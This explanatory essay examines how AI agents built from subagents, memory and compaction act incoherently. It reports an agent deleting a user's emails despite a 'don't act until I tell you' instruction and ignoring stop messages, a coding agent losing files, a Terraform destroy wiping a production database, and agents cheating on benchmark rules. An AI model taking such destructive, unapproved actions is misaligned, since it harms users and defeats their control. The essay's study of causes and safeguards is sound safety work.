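# Incoherent action in AI agents built from loosely coordinated components

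## The parts of an AI agent and how their actions conflict

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it has finished the task. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. On its own it can only produce text, but the software around it lets it search the web, edit files, send emails or buy things. People use agents to write programs, handle customer requests and manage calendars, often for long stretches without supervision.

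Builders assemble agents from a model that plans, a store of notes that serves as memory, tools for taking action, and often other agents that handle pieces of the task. These parts can work from different information, so one may undo what another has just done or continue something the user has called off. The natural remedy is to unify control of the parts. This may make the agent more predictable and better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what its user wants, but it may also let a single mistake affect everything the agent can access.

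### The loop

Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, is a convenient example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in detail. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, puts together a long text called the prompt. It contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and, at the end, the user's request. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as open the README. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The prompt now includes the contents of the README, so the model can call a tool to edit it. The cycle may repeat hundreds of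 times before the model produces its final reply. The most important output is usually the changed files rather than that reply.

The model in Codex retains nothing between calls, so every request must include the session's history. If the working folder changes during a session, the harness has to append a message with the new location, or the prompt will still contain the old one. Codex also confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can do only limited damage, but tools that the user adds from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits. Parts of a single agent can therefore work under different rules.

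The prompt can't grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at one time. The model's own output counts towards this limit. Quality tends to slip before the window is full. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a model recalls details less accurately as the text gets longer. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and a text of *n* tokens contains *n*² pairwise relationships, so doubling its length quadruples the number of relationships the model has to track. The decline is gradual, but steep enough that builders work hard to keep unnecessary text out of the window.

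Compaction saves room in the context window by replacing the earlier part of a session with a short summary. Memory saves room by having the agent write notes to a file outside the context window and read them back later. Anthropic's model Claude kept tallies and maps this way while playing a Pokémon game over thousands of steps, and it continued from its notes after the harness had cleared its context. Both techniques keep information away from the model, so each can also lose facts. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter only later. A side constraint, which is a user's standing instruction on how a task may be done ("do not act until I confirm"), could plausibly be lost this way, since it may have no bearing on most of the work.

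An agent's planner may be no more than the model writing down its steps, though diagrams often show it as a separate component. In Codex, for example, the model uses a planning tool to record and update a list of steps, then carries them out itself. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that "memory and planning modules" are often just ways of handling information within the agent's context window. The differences between tools matter more for safety. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) separates tools that fetch data from tools that act, for instance by sending an email or updating a customer's record, and adds that an agent can itself serve as a tool for another agent.

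### Subagents, orchestrators and peers

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, usually with its own context window. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts without the main agent's conversation. It receives only the prompt that the main agent writes for it, so that prompt must include any file location, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. Only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent. A subagent might work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, which the main agent may shorten again for the user. By default, the subagent runs in the background, so the main agent carries on with other work and receives the report later.

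Developers use subagents because subagents can work at the same time without filling the main agent's context window with every page they read. Anthropic reports that this arrangement substantially outperformed single agents on complex research tasks.

With several agents there has to be some way of dividing the work. Most systems resemble one of the following layouts, or a mixture of them:

- **Single agent.** One loop does everything, from reading the request to the last tool call.
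- **Orchestrator with workers.** An orchestrator, which may be an agent or a fixed program, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The workers generally do not see the whole task, and as Reid and colleagues point out, an orchestrator that divides it badly spoils everything downstream.
- **Peers.** Agents deal with each other directly, and in the purest form none of them is in charge. The "agent teams" that Anthropic offers in Claude Code are a mixture: teammates message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list, but one agent leads the team, assigns tasks and combines the results. Peers may also have separate standing jobs, like a personnel agent and a finance agent in one company, and talk only where their work meets.

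OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* advises starting with one agent whenever possible. It warns that splitting into several agents too early adds more prompts to maintain and more points that need approval, and may not improve the work.

### Incoherent action

A model can draw only on its training and on what its context window contains. Training may supply general knowledge, such as how hotels charge for late cancellations, but not what this user wrote ten minutes ago. Two parts with different contexts therefore act, in effect, on different beliefs about the same task, even when they run the same model and neither reasons incorrectly. The result can be incoherent action, in which parts of one system undo, contradict or ignore each other's actions, so that together the actions serve no single plan.

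In a simple invented example, a traveller has a flight to Lisbon on Tuesday and a hotel room there until Thursday. She tells her travel assistant that the client wants her to stay until Friday, so the orchestrator starts a subagent in the background with the prompt "extend the hotel booking to Friday". A minute later she writes that the client has called off the meeting and she is staying at home. The orchestrator starts another subagent with the prompt "cancel the Lisbon flight", and that subagent cancels it. Meanwhile the hotel subagent, whose context window holds only the earlier instruction, finds the room free and extends the booking. Both subagents report success, but the traveller now owes the hotel for three nights she won't use.

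Each subagent did its job as defined by its own prompt. A tester who examined the hotel subagent alone would have passed it. Reid and colleagues make the general point that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. One cause they list is that each agent has only part of the relevant information.

The trouble gets worse with every handoff, the point at which one component passes work or information to another. Suppose that each handoff preserves the needed facts 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they survive five handoffs is then

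0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. Five is not many. An orchestrator that briefs one subagent, receives its report, briefs a second with what the first found, receives that report and summarises everything for the user has already made five handoffs. To keep the facts intact 90% of the time over such a chain, each handoff would have to preserve them about 98% of the time.

The calculation is better read as a reason to count handoffs than as a forecast, because both the 90% figure and the independence of the handoffs are assumptions. If the same model writes every summary, it may tend to keep and drop the same kinds of detail, so a fact that survives the first handoff will probably survive the rest. In the extreme case, the whole chain would do as well as a single handoff. Agents can also look things up again. However, Reid and colleagues observe that an agent typically accepts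 flawed input from another agent as a valid premise, so a small early error can grow as later agents build on it.

Incoherent action is easy to confuse with unpredictability and misalignment. Language models generate text partly by random sampling, so the same agent with the same prompt may book a cheap hotel on one run and an expensive one on the next. That makes it unpredictable, but its actions within each run may still fit together. (Some researchers use "incoherence" for this variation, measured as the share of a model's errors that comes from inconsistency rather than steady bias.) An agent may also pursue the wrong goal consistently. A travel assistant that always picked the hotel paying it the highest commission would be coherent but misaligned. A 2025 essay by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) similarly treats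 random variation, the misalignment of a single agent and harmful interaction between agents as separate sources of risk, and argues that interactions can go wrong even when every agent is aligned.

The remedies therefore differ. Removing the randomness would not have helped the traveller, because the hotel subagent would have extended her booking on every run. A model better aligned with her interests would not have helped either, unless it had been told that the meeting was cancelled.

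When a system has several agents, the way they fail also depends on whether they share an objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure on this basis. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents with different objectives reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people do not want, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high at customers' expense. The travel assistant is a typical case of miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues think agents are most likely to share an objective when one person or organisation deploys several of them on a joint task.

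They also tested this in a small experiment. To clear a path for emergency vehicles, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The experimenters created the conflict on purpose, so the results show that individually sound habits can combine badly, but not how often agents clash in ordinary use.

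Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable. The expectation about miscoordination is reasonable, but, as they note, agents also have to recognise when there is something to coordinate about. In the travel example, the orchestrator could have messaged the hotel subagent, but it would first have had to connect the cancelled meeting with a job already under way. Their categories also leave out failures that could arise in much the same way in a single system, such as a lone agent breaking an instruction because it has dropped out of the agent's context. Incoherent action includes both this failure and the one in the travel example, which have the same cause, a missing fact.

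### Three meanings of unified control

Unified control, or putting one thing in charge, can mean any of three arrangements, and a system may have one without the others. The travel assistant, for example, had an orchestrator from the start.

*Shared information* means that all parts work from the same facts. Claude Code offers a version of this with forks, which are subagents that begin with a copy of the conversation so far. But the copy goes out of date. A fork started before the traveller's second message would still have extended the hotel booking, so the parts have to keep sharing information while they work. Even then, parts can respond to the same facts in incompatible ways.

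*One writer* means that only one part may change things, while the others read and advise. Developers can set this up by restricting tools, for example by letting a subagent search files but not edit them. In the travel example, the subagents would look up prices and cancellation terms, and a single agent would make and cancel all bookings. That agent could still be misinformed, but its history would include its own earlier actions, so it would be less likely to extend a hotel stay just after cancelling the flight.

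*One responsible part* means that one part is responsible for the whole result. According to OpenAI's guide to orchestration, developers should first decide which agent owns the final answer to the user. A manager can keep that role and call on specialists as tools, or it can pass the conversation to a specialist. OpenAI uses the word "handoff" only for the second arrangement. An orchestrator responsible for all the traveller's bookings would compare the two reports, find a hotel without a flight and cancel the room. This works only if the orchestrator actually checks and the hotel allows a refund.

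All three arrangements carry a risk of correlated failure, in which many components make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a context or a controller. Shared information spreads false facts as efficiently as true ones. A sole writer needs every permission the task requires, so an attacker who takes control of it gets them all. If the responsible part misunderstands the request, there may be no other part to correct it. How much protection each arrangement provides in return for these risks has to be measured, and incidents and experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide separate tests of the three.

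## Memory against instruction: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

A single agent can also act incoherently, because the contents of its context window change over a long session. In February 2026 an agent deleted emails that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked it only to review. Her post about it drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of earlier parts of a session. Three papers from later that year measured how often compaction loses instructions like hers.

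### What happened

Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and gave it orders from her phone through a messaging app. For weeks she had used it on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete. This worked well, so she gave it access to her real inbox. Her message told the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

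The agent began deleting anyway. The screenshot shows it running one command after another, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, and International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports the loss of thousands. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

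The screenshots are good evidence of what the agent did, but the explanation is Yue's own. She wrote that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Confirming this would require the compaction summary or a session log. In a second screenshot, the agent admits violating her instruction and apologises. The apology is weak evidence of the cause, since a model writes such replies from whatever is in its context at the time and can't inspect why it acted as it did earlier.

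A comment in the agent's commands mentions a "keep list", so the agent still had the results of its review when it was breaking the rule. This supports Yue's account, because a summary that kept the progress and dropped the rule would produce this behavior, but so would an agent that disregarded the rule. When another user suggested that standing instructions to "be proactive" were to blame, Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed one.

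The ignored stop messages probably have a separate cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that, as readers told Yue, a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw, so the harness itself responds to it. None of her messages was a plain "stop". Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases and allowed punctuation after them (OpenClaw, 2026). The harness had therefore most likely treated her orders as ordinary text for the model. The new version still requires the whole message to match a recognised phrase, and the release notes do not list "Stop don't do anything".

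As far as the reports show, one agent did all the work. Only that agent could change the inbox, and it alone was responsible for the result, so two of the three forms of unified control were in place. It lacked the third, shared information, between the parts of the session before and after compaction. Compaction works like a handoff here, even though the same agent is on both sides.

### How compaction loses a rule

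*Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking the quality of compaction, describes how the agent pauses, a language model writes a summary of the session, the summary replaces the original context, and the agent resumes. The summarising model is often the same one that does the task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

ℓ(H) ≥ α · L,

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history H in tokens, L is the model's context limit and α is the fraction of the limit at which the harness steps in. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. From then on the model receives C(H), the summary, in place of H. If C(H) omits a rule, the model has no way to know that the rule existed.

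In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, summarisers shrank a 100,000-token history by a factor of 182 on average, to roughly 550 tokens. The length of a summary hardly depends on how much there is to summarise. One summariser wrote 533 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 631 about one ten times as long. A longer history therefore has far more material to fit into nearly the same space, which makes a one-line rule easier to leave out. On one set of agent sessions, summarisers kept up to about 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the sessions grew. A small test inbox would not reveal this problem, and if the inbox is small enough, compaction never happens.

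Length alone doesn't explain why summaries lose rules before other things. Wang and colleagues point out that removing a side constraint leaves the goal of the task intact. A summary without the rule will therefore look like a good basis for carrying on. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that a summarising model keeps what it needs to continue, whereas constraints matter only for continuing correctly. This is a hypothesis, but it fits what the summarisers leave out.

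The wording of a summary prompt matters less than one might hope, since rules disappear under both Anthropic's default prompt and OpenClaw's. Anthropic's is a request for anything useful for continuing, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." OpenClaw's has a heading for constraints and preferences, with an instruction to list any that the user mentioned.

A rule's position in the history also affects whether it survives compaction. Wang and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw's prompt and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The rule survived 36% of the time when it was in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. They attribute the difference to the rule's distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. Users who state their rules at the outset, as most people would, therefore put them where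 they are least likely to survive.

### The incident rebuilt

Wang and colleagues also recreated the inbox incident. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and gave gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete them. In the opening message, they asked the agent to suggest what to delete, added "don't act until I tell you to", and told it to keep going until it had covered the whole inbox. Whenever the agent stopped, a script sent a message to keep going, but never one approving a deletion. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's prompt.

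In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. The script then sent an instruction to continue, and the agent deleted ten emails.

The summaries kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These figures are less precise than they look, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 runs, each continued with five different phrases such as "Keep going." The 25 sessions with the constraint therefore relied on only five summaries. The difference is still large, and the experiment shows that compaction can produce the behaviour Yue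 saw, though not that it did so in her case.

When the script restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, violations fell from 30 sessions to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Losing the rule therefore accounted for most of the violations in this experiment, but a model can still break a rule that is in its context.

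To find out how general the loss is, Wang and colleagues placed 15 different constraints at the start of long sessions and had another model check whether each summary still contained them. On a sample of 50, the model's judgments all matched a human annotator's. The table gives the percentage of constraints that the summaries kept.

| Method of compaction | Agent using tools | Web research | Long chat |
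|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
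| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The average is 17%, as Wang and colleagues report in their abstract. It includes two methods that write no summary and could hardly have kept a rule from the first message. Without them, the average is about 23%. The chat column is also harsher than ordinary use, because each chat joins about 128 separate conversations end to end, and a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first as lapsed. The tool-use and research columns are more realistic, and the best combination in them, GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt, did well. In a further test on 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%, but GPT-5.4-mini was not tested.

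Wang and colleagues tested whether losing a rule changes an agent's behavior by letting gpt-oss-120b respond freely, with tools, to requests that touched on six of the constraints. It complied 28% of the time when it had never received the rule and 32% after compaction, so compaction removed almost all of the rule's effect. It complied 73% of the time with the full history in view, and 99.7% when the rule was placed directly after the summary. Some of Yue's readers recommended a larger context window, but the 73% figure shows that an agent follows a rule much less reliably when the rule sits 100,000 tokens back, even if no one removes it.

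### The summariser and the agent

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) examines which component is at fault. Each test session begins with a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. A series of harmless tasks follows, and then a request that breaks the rule if the agent simply carries it out, such as sending a draft contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the resulting tool call, so no one has to interpret the agent's reply.

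Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, the overall violation rate rose to 30%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of sessions, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. A panel of three judge models checked whether the rule had survived in the summaries from 81 compacted sessions. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 sessions where the summary had lost it and in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it.

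The strongest evidence for the cause comes from an experiment on GLM-5.1. The model followed the rule in an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. Violations returned to zero after Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen then had three models each write summaries, and had each model act on its own summaries and those of the other two. The table gives the percentage of sessions with a violation.

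| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but broke the rule in more than half of the sessions when it worked from another model's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser rather than the agent. The table mostly supports this. Averaged over the three agents, the violation rate is 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's. But the agent also matters, since the rate averaged over the three summarisers is 55% when DeepSeek acts, 38% when GLM acts and 29% when Claude acts. Each pairing of agent and summariser has only 15 sessions, so a single session changes its rate by about seven points. The large gap between GLM's summaries and the others is therefore more reliable than the smaller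 gaps.

The agent and the summariser could each pass a test on their own. The agent follows every rule in its context. The summariser takes no action that could break a rule, and its summaries are good enough for the work to continue. The violation appears only when the agent acts on the summary, so a test has to run the two together in a session long enough to trigger compaction.

The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. Five of Chen's nine tasks involved soft rules, meaning company policies that a model has no reason to follow unless someone tells it to, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four involved hard safety norms, which models largely follow from training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the soft rules and by 6 for the hard norms,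 with no rise for disclosing personal data or switching off security logs. Safety tests often concentrate on hard norms, so compaction would look fairly harmless in their results. Yue's instruction was a soft rule, because deleting old newsletters is normal for an email assistant and was wrong only because of her message.

The overall figure of 30% depends on how much the harness compresses the session. Chen deliberately set a tight limit on the summaries. In a separate series, as the limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of surviving rules fell from 88% to 23% and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows longer summaries would lose fewer rules. But long sessions go through compaction repeatedly, and after four rounds Chen recorded violations in 78% of sessions.

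### Good scores, missing rules

Developers may not notice even a fault this large, and Salle and colleagues offer a good explanation of why. They ran agents on three long benchmarks, in which the agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild a program from scratch or train a small language model. They varied the number of tokens at which compaction starts, from 160,000 to 380,000, so that it happened often or hardly ever.

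Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the paper benchmark when compaction came early. None of the alternative methods tested did better than an ordinary summary by the agent's own model.

The summaries also lost rules. The program-building task came with three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no implementation that merely wraps the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary builds on the last, so an omitted rule stays lost unless something restates it. Here too, the prompt had asked for constraints that should persist. The losses varied widely by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting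 0.51.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". An agent that forgets its progress can check its files, which are also what the benchmark scores. The rules exist only in the conversation, and a score for the finished program is weak evidence that the agent followed them.

They found the same pattern in ordinary use. They collected 269 user constraints from 44 recorded sessions between people and a coding agent, and 81% of these constraints survived the next compaction. That is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%, but the two numbers measure different things. More than a third of the 269 constraints described what to build, and only 6% of these were lost in the summaries, compared with 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. "Don't action until I tell you to" is the kind of instruction that was lost most often.

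Salle and colleagues' results also give a reason not to blame every violation on a lost rule. Some of their agents cheated on the program-building task, but they started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in view, so forgetting can't explain why they began. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to write it into its summary, in which case the cheating would cause the loss.

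### Keeping rules outside the summary

Instructing the summariser more firmly helps only a little. When Wang and colleagues told it to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses, the share of constraints that survived in long chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B. They and Chen both got much better results when they didn't rely on the summary to preserve rules.

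Wang and colleagues use a small language model as an extractor. It reads each message from the user and, if the message contains a lasting constraint, adds a one-sentence version to a list. After each compaction, the harness appends the list to the summary. This preserved between 90% and 95% of constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The method takes little processing time, at most about 13 seconds for a session of 100,000 tokens.

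In Chen's version, constraint pinning, the harness keeps the rules in a protected store, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still there. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only part of an uncompacted conversation.

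A violation rate of zero is probably too optimistic for long sessions. Chen's agents face one forbidden request and respond with one tool call. The agent in the rebuilt inbox incident had many chances to delete something and a script that encouraged deletion, and it still violated the restated rule in 13 of 100 sessions.

Pinning also depends on recognising a rule. It works for rules that someone can quote, but not for those that a user only implies. The extractor did worst on constraints about actions, the type Yue needed, although it still caught 88% of them. It is prompted to skip instructions that apply only to the current task, and to test doubtful cases by asking whether the instruction would still hold if the user moved on to something unrelated. Yue's sentence was about "this inbox", so it could well fail that test.

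Rules can also become outdated. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but does not remove old ones. If Yue had later told the agent to go ahead, "don't act until I tell you to" would have stayed on the list, and the agent would have had to work out which instruction still applied. It would probably have asked an unnecessary question, which is a milder failure than deleting an inbox.

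Where the harness keeps the rule matters as much as whether it keeps it. OpenClaw has a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents, according to Tom's Hardware, effectively survive compaction, and after the incident the agent reported that it had saved Yue's rule to memory. But a file helps only if the harness puts its contents back into the prompt. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule had entered the session as a memory entry, nearly as much as when the user had simply typed it (50 points). When the rule stood in the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the prompt that many harnesses leave untouched, there was no rise. (A written safety specification can serve a similar purpose for a team of agents.)

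All of these remedies put the rule back in the model's context and rely on the model to follow it. Wang and colleagues note that the delete tool in the rebuilt incident had no approval step. If the harness had blocked every deletion until the user confirmed it, the inbox would have been safe whatever the summary contained. Giving the agent permission to read emails but not delete them would also have protected the inbox. Such checks suit rules about particular tools. Software can't easily enforce an instruction like "write in a tone my clients would expect", so such rules will still depend on what the summary, or a list beside it, includes.

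## Belief against file system: the Gemini CLI data loss

The inbox agent went wrong after an instruction disappeared from its context. An agent that keeps every instruction can still do damage if its context contains false information about the files it is working on. This seems to have happened in July 2025, when Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to reorganise a folder.

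### What happened to the files

Gupta is not a developer. He was experimenting with "vibe coding", in which people describe a program to a model and let it write the code, and he wanted to compare Gemini CLI with Claude Code. According to a copy on frontpage of the Hacker News discussion of his post, he asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and "move all the existing files within this folder to 'anuraag_xyz project'". The agent found that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside, so it ran one command to create a new folder alongside the old one and another to move the files there. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the first command failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked.

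Gupta found no new folder on his desktop and asked the agent to undo what it had done. The agent couldn't find the folder either, and eventually wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which summarises Mashable's coverage, adds that only the last file survived and that Google did not respond to a request for comment.

The loss is fairly well documented. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates it to 21 July and cites Gupta's bug report and a log of the session. The explanation is much less well supported. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command worked and had analysed it with the help of AI. In its confession, the agent wrote only that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". The press was therefore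 repeating an explanation that came largely from language models.

Gupta's explanation is that the Windows move command renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before. The tldr pages' *move* confirms the renaming. But the agent had tried to move all the files with a single command, and one commenter pointed out that Windows doesn't allow this when the destination isn't a folder. The log may come from PowerShell, a Windows command line with its own version of the command. According to Microsoft, if the folder is missing, that version gives the first file the folder's name, then stops with an error and leaves the other files where they were. That doesn't fit either, because commenters who read the log noted that only subfolders were left in the original folder. Perhaps the new folder did exist, somewhere outside the area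 the agent could search.

It is therefore unclear how the files vanished. But according to Gupta, the agent never checked that the folder existed before moving files into it, and that check would have been useful whichever explanation is correct.

### Three files and a missing folder

The kind of overwriting Gupta described does happen when files are moved one at a time. On Unix-like systems, the `mv` command moves files, and Karlosoft's *Manual of MV(1) (v2.47)* describes one version of it. If the destination is an existing folder, `mv` moves the files into it. Otherwise, `mv` renames the file to the destination's name if the user has named only one, and reports an error if the user has named several.

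Suppose an agent tries to create a folder called "archive", fails, and then moves three files there in separate commands.

| Command | What the agent expects | What is on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "archive" | An empty folder | No folder |
| Move notes.txt to "archive" | A folder with one file | A file called "archive" that contains the notes |
| Move budget.xlsx to "archive" | A folder with two files | A file called "archive" that contains the budget |
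| Move photo.jpg to "archive" | A folder with three files | A file called "archive" that contains the photo |

All three moves can finish without an error, even though the notes and the budget are lost. A single command to move all three files would have been safer, because `mv` would have refused it. In the Windows command prompt, Microsoft documents that `move` asks before overwriting a file, but not when it runs from a batch script, and an agent may well run its commands from one.

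A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lost 883 photos in a similar way. According to the user's Cursor forum post, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, the agent wrote a loop to rename the photos using a feature of the command-line program bash, but ran it in a different one, zsh. The part of each new name that should have come from the old one was empty, so every photo got the same name and replaced the one before it. Only one file of about 50 KB was left. The request was clear and the agent had full access to the folder, but it didn't check beforehand that the new names were different, or afterwards that the number of files was the same.

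### How the picture and the disk come apart

The model has to infer the present state of the disk from the commands and outputs in its context. If *B* is the agent's picture, *W* is the actual state and *a* is an action, then each step changes both:

*B*′ = expected(*B*, *a*)  and  *W*′ = actual(*W*, *a*).

The two still agree only if they agreed beforehand and the tool did what the model expected. The agent then chooses its next action to suit *B*′, but the action changes *W*′. In the example, moving the budget is sensible if "archive" is a folder and destructive if it is a file. The action follows from the reasoning, unlike in the reasoning–action mismatch that researchers have found in recorded runs of agents.

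The tool's output can correct the model's picture of the file system if it reaches the model and the model takes it into account. A command normally returns a number when it finishes, with zero meaning success, but the harness has to pass that number to the model. One Hacker News commenter had seen a coding tool that didn't register whether a command had failed, and output so truncated that it was useless. These are anecdotes, but they are a reason not to assume that the model misread an error message in Gupta's case, since it may never have received one.

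### A record that listed the wrong servers

In February 2026, a command worked as documented but deleted the wrong things. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata. He managed the course website with Terraform, a program that sets up servers and databases in the cloud. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists what it has created, and uses it to work out what to add or remove. Its "destroy" command deletes everything on the list.

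Grigorev was using Claude Code on a new laptop to set up a second website. His state file was still on the old computer, so Terraform had no record of his existing resources. In a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that the plan included about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had switched off permission checks, so the agent was already creating them by the time he stopped it. He told it to delete only the duplicates and not to touch the live production system.

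While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, and the old state file, which listed the entire course website, replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. Some of the duplicates were awkward to delete individually, so the agent proposed running "terraform destroy", reasoning that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev agreed and let it run. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the rest of the website's infrastructure.

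This account is more reliable than the explanation of Gupta's loss because Grigorev teaches Terraform, blames himself, and says Amazon's support staff confirmed what had been deleted. Fortune (2026), which spoke to him, also traced the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop.

The state file was wrong for the job twice. At first it omitted servers that existed, so Terraform created duplicates. Later it included servers that the agent was supposed to leave alone, so Terraform deleted them. The deletion command succeeded, so checking for error messages would not have helped, but a list of what it was about to delete would have included the production database. Grigorev had asked for such a list before the agent deleted the duplicates, but the agent then switched to a different method of deletion.

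### Checking, and what it costs

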